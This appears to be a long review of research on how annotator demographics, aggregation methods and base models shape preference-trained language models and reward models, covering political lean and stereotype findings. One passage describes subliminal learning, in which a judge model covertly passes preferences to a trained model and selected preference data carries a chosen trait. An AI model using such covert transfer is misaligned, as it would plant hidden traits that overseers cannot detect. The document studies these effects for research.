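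*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels, using comments rated for toxicity by 5,002 people. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average of her group. The basic model had a separate component for each annotator. A second version added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and a third replaced these groups with random ones of the same sizes. The real groups predicted labels no better than the random ones. Because the model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, the result shows only that demographics add nothing to that information.

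Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Adding an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but adding an anonymous identification number for each annotator helped much more. For people with no ratings in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

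To explain the improvement, the researchers compared annotators with common and rare profiles. The improvement came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. The model had used the profiles to recognise individual annotators and had learned little about how groups such as older women rate text. It had no information on annotators' politics, religion or attitudes, so the experiment does not show whether those would have helped.

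*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) seems to contradict this. Pei and Jurgens recruited 262 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race to rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between people with different levels of education.

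Their significance tests probably overstate the evidence for demographic differences. Each person rated about 50 comments, and the analysis allows for differences between comments but not for some people being stricter than others, so it treats 50 ratings from one strict person almost as if they came from 50 people. If personal strictness accounted for a fifth of the remaining variation (an invented figure), the margins of error would be about 3.3 times as wide and none of the demographic differences in offensiveness ratings would be significant.

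Pei and Jurgens also found that White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They inferred that White people had probably supplied most of the original labels. But a representative American sample includes far more White annotators per comment, and averaging more ratings reduces noise, so the White annotators' average would correlate more strongly with the original scores even if every group judged alike.

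Pei and Jurgens also co-wrote *Beyond Demographics*, which uses the same offensiveness ratings. Both results can be true because, in Hu and Collier's analysis, demographics explained 2.9% of the variation in those ratings, which is enough to produce a difference between group averages but far too little to predict what a new annotator will choose.

### Why a small difference can still train a model

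Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain the contrast by splitting each rating into three parts:

rating = baseline for the text + shift for the annotator's group + individual remainder

Averaging over n annotators divides the variance of the third part by n but does not change the first two. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, give a post average ratings of 3.0 and 3.3, and individual ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains about 2% of the variation in ratings, and knowing an annotator's group reduces the typical error in predicting their rating only from 1.01 to 1.00.

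| Annotators drawn from each group | Chance that group B's average is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 86% |
| 100 | 98% |

If one person is picked from each group, guessing which of them will give the higher rating is little better than tossing a coin, but with a hundred people from each group, the averages will almost certainly fall in the expected order. A classifier or reward model trained on many thousands of labels learns something close to these averages. If a developer counted a post as toxic at an average of 3.15 or more, a large pool from group B would label this post toxic and a large pool from group A would not. The low percentages in Hu and Collier's analysis therefore don't rule out harm from the choice of annotators, but they do suggest that the effect is modest, because replacing one group with the other would change the labels only of posts near the threshold.

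In a small pool, such as the 20 or so people behind most of Anthropic's early data, who the individual annotators are can matter as much as which groups they belong to. In the example, the average of 20 people from the same group would typically differ from the group's true average by about 0.22 points, not much less than the gap between the groups.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in three real datasets. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text, and pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. Adding demographic profiles to language models brought little consistent improvement in predicting individuals' ratings, but it helped more with predicting the average rating of all annotators. In models the researchers had trained to reason about the profile,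 the squared error in predicting that average fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

### Beliefs as better predictors

Annotators' beliefs about race are more directly related to how they judge a racist post than their race, age or party is. People in the same demographic group hold different beliefs, so a group label can predict ratings only as well as it predicts the beliefs behind them. The correlations that Sap and colleagues published allow a rough check of this. Racist beliefs and conservative politics correlated at 0.70 in their first study. Racist beliefs would still correlate at about −0.38 with how offensive annotators found the anti-Black posts if politics were held constant, but conservative politics would correlate with those ratings at only about −0.02 if racist beliefs were held constant.

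Part of this advantage comes from the overlap between the scale and the posts, and five questions about beliefs may measure a person's views more precisely than one about politics. But *Whose Values?* (2025) reports a related result from a study where people judged which of 19 values, such as achievement or personal security, a social media post expressed. In an analysis that also included age and party, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post for eight of the 19 values.

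Demographics and politics predict some choices very well. In Hu and Collier's comparison, voters' characteristics, including their attitudes and behaviour, explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012. American parties have sorted people by identity and opinion, whereas judging a rude comment depends more on personal taste. Annotators' politics may well predict their choices between two answers about abortion or gun control better than they predict their ratings of a tweet. Studies of toxic language could therefore understate how much an annotator pool's politics matters on the questions where an assistant's slant is most contested.

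## Models trained separately on the ratings of different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between groups' ratings carry over into the models trained on them. They collected ratings from several groups, trained a separate model on each group's ratings and compared the models' answers. This design comes close to the controlled comparison needed to support a causal claim about annotators.

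### Five answers each for 1,095 people

The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. The researchers selected the prompts about gender from existing collections used to test models for bias and harmful output. Many are hostile, such as the question of why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid.

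Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a chat model without the usual safety training, wrote the answers. To vary them, the researchers either gave it no instruction or told it to reply as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. German participants saw translations.

Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. For each answer, they said on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that it was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality, or 27,375 in all. Everyone read the same definitions of these qualities. Toxicity covered rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on particular groups. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions.

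Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure refers to odds. If 30% of women's ratings called an answer toxic, the estimate implies about 26% of men's. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of calling an answer emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. If the share was 40% among liberals and White participants, it would be about 46% among conservatives and 49% among Black participants. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but in the regression tables that figure belongs to sensitivity.)

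These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 70 demographic coefficients in the five regressions, seven have p-values of 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one. However, conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on toxicity, and neither did Black and White participants. Opposite reactions to the "patriarchy" and "equality" answers could have cancelled out in these averages.

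### How far the models differed

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. They treated the better-rated answer as the preferred one and used the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven starting models and pooled the results. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the new models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and to label each answer as emotionally aware or not.

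| Groups compared | Quality trained and scored | Difference between the models | Effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 (p = 0.002) | −0.242 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 (p = 0.010) | +0.083 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 (p = 0.001) | +0.083 |

A toxicity gap of 0.035 could mean every answer was slightly milder, or about one answer in 29 went from extremely toxic to harmless. A gap of 0.049 in emotional awareness means about five more answers in every hundred passed the test. The gender gap is about a seventh of the total effect of toxicity training. The other two gaps are more than half the total effect of training on emotional awareness, although that total is small.

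Each pair of models differed significantly in only one of the two qualities. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and the liberal-conservative and White-Black pairs did not differ significantly in toxicity.

The p-values probably overstate how far these results would hold for other annotators. All seven starting models learned from the same people, so agreement among them doesn't show that another sample of conservatives would have the same effect. The sample included 208 conservatives and 138 Black participants, and the Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The experiment didn't compare models trained on random halves of the same group, which would have been a useful check.

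That check matters because people within each group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 for both women and men. These figures are for toxicity ratings. The political and ethnic comparisons used ratings of emotional awareness, for which the paper doesn't report alpha by group.

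The groups also rated only some of the same answers. With 690 ratings spread at random over 1,761 answers, only about a third of the answers rated by one group would also appear in an equally large sample from the other. Random assignment prevents a consistent bias but leaves chance differences between the two training sets. The groups may also have differed in other ways. If Black participants were more likely than White participants to live in the United States, the ethnic comparison would partly be a comparison between countries.

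The starting models also limit the conclusions. All seven were small chat models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, whose makers had omitted or removed safety training. Two scored at about chance on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Toxicity in such models can fall a long way, so the same ratings could have less effect on a current assistant that rarely produces toxic text. The effect could also differ on questions about taxes or religion, since every prompt concerned gender.

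### What the emotional awareness score measures

Ali and colleagues at one point describe the higher scores of models trained on liberal and White participants' feedback as "improvements". This assumes that GPT-4o-mini's scores are the right measure of emotional awareness. Conservative and Black participants more often recognised emotional awareness in the original answers, including some that other participants presumably found lacking. A model trained on their ratings may show emotional awareness in a form that they would recognise but GPT-4o-mini would not detect.

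GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and none of the groups rated them. If Black participants preferred the answers of the model trained on Black feedback, the gap of 0.046 would partly measure the difference between GPT-4o-mini's scores and their preferences. Two human experts scored 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. Random scoring errors would largely average out, but a consistent bias toward the style that liberals or White participants liked would not. Fifty answers are too few to rule out a bias large enough to produce a five-point gap.

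DPO learns only which of two answers is better, so conservatives' higher ratings don't by themselves explain the difference between the models. Suppose liberals rate two answers 2 and 4, and conservatives rate them 3 and 5. Both groups prefer the second answer, so their ratings would train the model in the same direction. If conservatives instead rated both answers 4, DPO would have no preference to learn from. A group that gives higher ratings might therefore produce a model with a lower score because its ratings distinguish less between answers, even if the group values emotional awareness just as much.

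The emotional awareness score may also measure general pleasantness. Models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 on it, not significantly less than the 0.083 gained by models trained on emotional awareness ratings. Participants distinguished more clearly between the qualities. Of the answers they found emotionally aware, they rated about a fifth as toxic and a third as stereotypically biased. For example, a reply to an angry man can consider his feelings and still demean women.

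Toxicity is easier to interpret because most people want less of it in answers to hostile questions. But the toxicity scores are also GPT-4o-mini's judgements, and an evasive answer might score as well as a thoughtful one.

### Majority votes, averages and the amount of data

Participants rated the same answer differently in 85% of cases, so the researchers compared five methods of combining ratings, using all participants' toxicity ratings. The number of labels for full consensus is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement.

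| Method | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that "disagreement carries meaningful signal" and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. But the two methods also used different amounts of data, which could explain much of the gap.

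The clearest case is full consensus, which left about 15% of the answers. A DPO example needs two answers to the same prompt. If unanimity on one answer is independent of unanimity on another, only about 2% of possible pairs would have unanimous ratings for both answers. The weak result for full consensus could therefore come almost entirely from a lack of training examples, a problem the researchers acknowledge in their methods description.

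Using one person's rating, chosen at random, keeps minority opinions in roughly their original proportions, because a dissenter is as likely to be chosen as anyone else. Yet this method did slightly worse than majority voting, so preserving the mix of opinions brought no visible benefit when the number of labels was the same.

Averaging did much better with 1,761 labels, even though it also reduces each answer's ratings to a single number. This is probably because an average uses every rating, while a majority vote often discards some. Answers had only 3.1 ratings on average. When two people disagree, or three people choose three different points on the scale, the random tie-break keeps only one person's rating. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 5 average to 2.67, which rounds to 3, but a majority vote could return 1, 2 or 5.

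*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the preferences of crowdworkers and experts on 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two people from each pool. The two experts disagreed on half the pairs. The crowdworkers' and experts' verdicts differed on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for ties.

Findings also differ in other recent work on how much information a majority vote loses. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group separately produced better classifiers than using majority labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found less benefit from keeping annotators' labels separate. On disputed posts in a hate-speech dataset, its classifiers matched the majority about 70% of the time, including one with a separate component for each annotator. That classifier averaged its components' predictions, which could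 have hidden minority views it had learned.

Some disagreement among annotators is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without holding a settled opinion. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Keeping every rating would also keep these annotators' answers, so a developer who wants to preserve minority values first has to distinguish those values from careless or improvised judgements.

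Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale. Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 with the five-point ratings, 0.225 with the ratings merged into three categories, and 0.198 with two categories. The two-category version discarded neutral ratings, so it again used less data. Annotators gave no new ratings on the shorter scales, so the test measures the effect of discarding detail after collection. People might also rate differently if they had only two options.

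Taken at face value, several technical choices changed toxicity more than the annotators' gender did. Models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 0.035, compared with 0.044 between five-point and two-category ratings and 0.071 between averaging and majority voting. The training algorithm made a difference of 0.139. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, lowered it by only 0.020. But the larger effects are on how much a model improves on a goal that the groups broadly share, and a small effect of gender could still matter more for questions on which women and men want different answers.

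### Can neutral ratings carry unrelated opinions?

Annotators might also pass on opinions on subjects their ratings don't cover. If British and Mexican annotators prefer different styles of answer about hotels, a model might connect the style with a country and then move towards that country's views on religion or the environment.

Researchers tested this idea in a small exploratory experiment, using ratings by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models. They chose about 600 preference pairs per country, only from conversations without an assigned topic, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs. They then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

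All four models matched American and British opinion at about 0.74, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Chilean and Mexican opinion at 0.70 to 0.72. None had a statistically reliable advantage on its own country. The US and UK models matched their own countries better than the average of the other three countries, but every model matched the US and UK better than Chile and Mexico, so this would happen even if the models had learned nothing about opinions from the ratings.

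The ratings had a slight effect on the models' style. The model trained on US ratings used more colons, and the one trained on UK ratings used more question marks. A classifier built to tell their outputs apart was right 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

This is weak evidence against hidden transfer. The model was tiny, the training sets were small, and the starting model's existing opinions could have masked a slight effect. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model on openly opinionated conversations, which would have shown whether their method could detect any transfer. The conversations may not have been neutral either, because participants could choose their own subjects.

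No larger replication with human ratings of neutral conversations appears to exist. The closest study, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), trained reward models on PRISM ratings from seven countries and tested each model on ratings by other people from the same country. Ordinary training on a country's ratings raised the average accuracy of a small reward model from 58.6% to 62.1%, but that of a newer 8-billion-parameter model only from 62.6% to 62.9%.

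Oh and colleagues also developed a method that focuses on ratings that differ from those of a general reward model, but gives less weight to the ones that differ most. They had the small model score the possible answers to survey questions and compared the scores with national opinion. Average similarity across four countries rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. It rose to about 92% each for Chile, Mexico and Canada, but fell slightly for Australia.

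This could be evidence that ratings carry national opinions, but it isn't a test of hidden transfer, because the PRISM data included controversial subjects. The researchers ran the survey comparison only for countries where their method had already worked best, and they didn't check whether the Chilean model matched Chile better than it matched Mexico. Three countries reached almost the same score, which might mean that training changed how evenly the model spread its scores but had little effect on whose opinions it favoured.

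Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, shows why that check matters. He trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. Both copies then gave different political answers from the original model, sometimes sharply so, but they changed in similar ways and in no clear liberal or conservative direction. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, he could have mistaken a general effect of training for Southern politics. Both copies also became less coherent, and they learned from example answers rather than ratings, so the experiment is only weak evidence about training on ratings.

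Hidden transfer is better established when a language model replaces the annotator. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small models to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same starting model that had been made to prefer a particular animal, and it scored each list by how likely it was to write that list itself. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, task and animals, the trained model's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and in several cases the animal the model named when asked hardly changed. In further tests, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers affected the trained models' answers. However, Kim and Choi detected no transfer of animal preferences from judges in a different model family.

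A human annotator has even less in common with the model than a judge from another family does, so human opinions are unlikely to spread by this route. But preference data can carry a trait between different models if someone selects the data for that purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a model to find existing preference pairs whose preferred answers it favored more strongly when given a chosen instruction. DPO on those pairs strengthened the corresponding trait more than DPO on randomly chosen pairs did, even in other models. Human annotators don't select data nearly that precisely, but a pool of annotators whose tastes happened to correlate with an opinion across many thousands of pairs could have a similar, weaker effect.

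## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different base models

Ali and colleagues varied the annotators and used the same starting models for each group. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, instead compared reward models built from different language models but trained on the same preference data. These reward models often did not rank answers similarly, which suggests that annotators' choices alone don't determine the scores.

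### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the models were built on Meta's Llama 3 family, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2 family, whose vocabulary has about 256,000.

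One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from a Gemma base model and one from a Llama base model. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and also scored "wonder" and "hope" highly. The Llama version ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

This contrast came from two models and one question. Across all ten models, whether two models shared a family explained 27% of the variation in how closely their rankings matched. Controlling for the models' positions on RewardBench removed most of that effect. But a model's family may influence its position, so the adjustment could have removed part of the effect of family.

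In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They measured values with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. "Agency" covers the pursuit of one's own goals and includes words such as "success", "freedom" and "ability". "Communion" covers relationships with others and includes "love", "family" and "friendship". Many entries in the lists are only stems, which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion turned "win" into "winter".

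Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did as answers to a question about the best thing, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave certain words high scores would favour them in answer to either question.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call medium. If rankings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.4 means that about 61% of the time, a randomly chosen Llama ranking would place agency words higher than a randomly chosen Gemma ranking would. Both families averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency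 words.

### Broad values, not party politics

Agency and communion don't correspond to political parties, since voters of any party can value both freedom and family. A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, supports this. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. When ranking words as answers to what the best thing is, Llama-based models placed fairness and authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models placed care, loyalty and sanctity words higher, so each group favored concerns from both political sides.

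These results are also less clear than those for agency and communion. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the families differed in the same direction whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. A model that ranks authority words higher in both cases may just score those words highly whatever the question.

Neither set of lists measures stereotypes about women, ethnic minorities or religious groups. The study therefore shows that the base model can affect a reward model's broad values, but not that it produces a particular political or demographic bias.

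### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues next looked for the same difference in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. The difference appeared in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Judging by the published test statistics, it accounted for about 17% of the variation left after other factors in the base versions and 22% in the tuned ones. Pretraining therefore seems to be the main source, though the companies' fine-tuning may have added to it.

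They also used the formula behind DPO to work out the reward that would turn one model into the other. Apart from a constant, this reward is proportional to ln(q/p), where p is a token's probability in the Gemma model and q its probability in the Llama model. But the ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

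score = ½ × (p + q) × ln(q / p)

If Gemma answered "Love" half the time and Llama a tenth of the time (invented figures), the score would be 0.3 × ln(0.2), or −0.48. A token with a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a trillion in the other would score almost zero.

In the comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This helps rule out model size as the explanation for the original result, a concern because three of the four Gemma-based reward models were much larger than any of the Llama-based ones.

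The comparison doesn't identify which pretraining text caused the difference. Meta and Google have not published their pretraining data, so outsiders can't check whether one company's data contains more writing about freedom or more writing by people who value it. The two model families also differ in their design and training.

### How many preferences it takes

To test whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from two instruction-tuned models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They used the same training settings for both, and trained on either about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork collection or samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from another collection. They repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps.

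The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start of training. Training both on the same Skywork preferences narrowed it over the first 4,000 steps, but a gap remained when training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

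The other collection gave similar results, and the gap shrank with more data. The researchers estimate that overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 preferences or more. This estimate is rough because they used small models and appear to have trained only one pair on each amount of data. It still suggests that the base model could easily outweigh the preferences that researchers collect from a single country or demographic group, which usually number far fewer than 100,000.

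The gap persisted in two other cases. A reward model built from Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the other two did not narrow during training on Skywork, and a gap remained with the largest dataset. Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also still differed markedly, but their training included a penalty meant to preserve the original model's ability to write text. The penalty may have preserved the original model's values too, so this case doesn't show that 630,000 preferences would be too few to close the gap in ordinary training.

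Inherited values can affect an assistant twice if its starting model and reward model come from the same family. Suppose the starting model answers "freedom" twice as often as "love", and the reward model has inherited a tendency to score "freedom" 0.3 higher. At a reward weight of 3, training would raise the odds of "freedom" over "love" from 2:1 to about 5:1. The researchers didn't train assistants with their reward models, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

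### Whose survey answers the scores resemble

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models from 2023 with the American public, using 493 questions from OpinionQA. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted these scores into shares that add up to one:

share of answer c = e^r(c) / (sum of e^r over all the answers)

The models best matched people from the American South with little formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well and people with strong political views relatively poorly. The ranking of income groups was almost identical across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, but the ranking of education groups varied more (0.42).

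Elle's results seem to conflict with OpinionQA, where the base model davinci was closest to people without a high-school diploma but the assistant text-davinci-003 was closest to postgraduates. Elle's reward models resemble the base model, even though they are supposed to drive the change from base model to assistant.

One explanation is that the reward models inherited their opinions from their base models. That would fit the results on agency and communion, but Elle didn't put the survey questions to the base models, so their answers can't be compared with the reward models' scores. The age of the reward models can't explain the conflict by itself, because text-davinci-003, released in 2022, is older than all seven. Newer reward models may still give different results, as Elle acknowledges.

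The method is a more likely explanation, because Elle's formula is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If a reward model scores four answers 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, the shares are 32%, 26%, 23% and 19%, so the model appears to have only weak preferences. If every score were ten times as large, the order would be the same but the shares would be 84%, 11%, 4% and 1%.

Reward models' scores differ greatly in scale. In the 2025 token search by Christian and colleagues, the variance of the scores was below 0.001 for one model and about 12 for another. As with the models in OpinionQA, closely spaced scores would make a reward model look closer to groups whose members disagree, while the very confident text-davinci-003 would look closer to groups whose members agree. Two models could therefore appear to favour different groups even if they preferred the same answers.

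*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found such an effect in 43 language models. The models matched a group better when its answers were more evenly spread, whatever the models' training data or procedure. This could also explain the poor match with people with strong political views, if they agree with one another more than moderates do. Comparing each reward model's highest-scoring answer with each group's most common answer in Elle's data would test this idea without depending on the scale.

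### Stereotypes about religion and race

Elle also tested the reward models for stereotypes. In one question from the BBQ benchmark, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model must decide who planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown" unless an extra sentence reports that the Christian confessed. A reward model called Beaver never favoured the "unknown" answer, while a small Pythia-based model strongly favoured it. Three others did fairly well.

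Elle removed the "unknown" answers from Beaver's results, which made chance accuracy 50%. In the religion category, Beaver was right on 60% of questions about Muslims, 39% about Christians and 36% about Jews. In the race category, it was right on 50% of questions about Asian people, 48% about Black people and 42% about Arabs. Its errors tended towards stereotypes, as it chose the stereotyped answer about 60% of the time when that answer was wrong.

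In the second test, StereoSet, models choose among a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a nonsensical sentence. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", for example, one option calls him a terrorist and another a pacifist. UltraRM, which did well on BBQ, favoured stereotyped sentences across all groups, and LLM-Blender favoured them for racial groups. Three other models chose about equally among the three kinds, including the nonsense, so their lack of a clear bias probably reflects poor comprehension. StereoSet's religious items concern only Muslims, Brahmins and the Bible, so they are a poor measure of religious bias in general.

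Stereotypes could also come from preference data. In the 2025 token search, "homosexuals" scored second lowest of about 128,000 tokens as an answer to "the greatest thing ever" in one Llama-based model, and "blacks" was near the bottom in a Gemma-based one. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in rejected answers, and that training against harmful text therefore makes the reward model penalize the words themselves. But "pathologist" was also near the bottom of the Gemma-based list, so a low score is not a reliable sign of hostility towards a group.

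### A left lean from training on facts

When a reward model trained on human preferences leans left, left-leaning annotators are an obvious possible cause. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model could lean left without annotators' political judgements. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models trained on human preferences gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

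The researchers then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used Pythia base models of three sizes and four datasets, which covered science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to elicit false answers, and everyday facts written by other models. Of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, 11 leaned left, and larger models usually leaned further left.

Political slant in the datasets is unlikely to be the main cause. About 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of each of the others had political content, and the researchers removed it before training. They also trained a simple classifier on sequences of up to three words to test whether wording could explain the lean. The classifier showed a similar lean only for the everyday facts.

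However, the test statements may have exaggerated the lean. One pair contrasts a call for equal rights for gay and transgender people with a claim that their rights undermine traditional values. A reward model that favours milder statements would choose the left-leaning one here, regardless of any political bias.

Another possibility is that training on facts favours the side whose positions fit the facts better. The results by topic are a partial test of this. For each topic, the table combines the models' overall lean with that topic's departure from it. Negative numbers mean higher scores for left-leaning statements. The two columns use different score scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

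| Topic | Models trained on human preferences | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models trained on facts leaned only slightly left on climate change and much further left on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. This counts against the idea that they lean left because they learned to recognize the left as factually correct. If that were the cause, the lean should be especially strong on climate change, because one side's position there often conflicts with established science.

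Inheritance from the base model fits the results better. The base model may have learned that left-leaning opinions and factual writing tend to appear in similar contexts, such as academic or journalistic prose. Training it to reward facts could then raise the scores of those opinions too. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations" that are hard to separate. Pythia's pretraining text also leans left, which makes a link between facts and left-leaning opinions plausible. The stronger lean in larger models would also fit this explanation if larger models learn such associations better.

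Fulay and colleagues did not settle what caused the left lean, and their fact-trained models all came from the Pythia family. Training models from several families on the same facts would better test whether the lean is inherited from the base model. But the experiment shows that a reward model can lean left without learning from any annotator's political choices, so its lean alone is poor evidence about the annotators' politics.

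### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A reward model can fail to learn some of the preferences it is trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model before and after training on Anthropic's public set of 160,800 preference pairs. Training raised the model's agreement with the annotators from 57% to 74% of pairs, so it still scored the rejected answer higher in 26%. In 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the annotators before training but not after.

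Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. It rated 73% of them as equal. Among the rest, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. The researchers suggest that the two models may have learned a similar understanding of these qualities in pretraining, although they couldn't examine the pretraining data.

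Noise in the annotators' choices could produce the same result. When an annotator picks the worse answer by mistake, a good reward model and a good judge should both disagree with the choice. Anthropic's crowdworkers often disagreed with its researchers, so a reward model that matched every choice would probably have memorized many errors. The 26% therefore doesn't measure inherited bias. Training did change how the model scored some broad qualities. Before training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than otherwise similar harmful text, and afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher.

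Associations with dialect are harder to change. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's preference data with DPO and two other methods. They showed the models tweets in African American and mainstream English, and measured which personality traits and jobs the models linked to the speakers. The original Llama model linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English and neutral traits to mainstream English. All three methods left this pattern largely intact. Mistral, another open model, started with a different pattern, which DPO also left largely intact.

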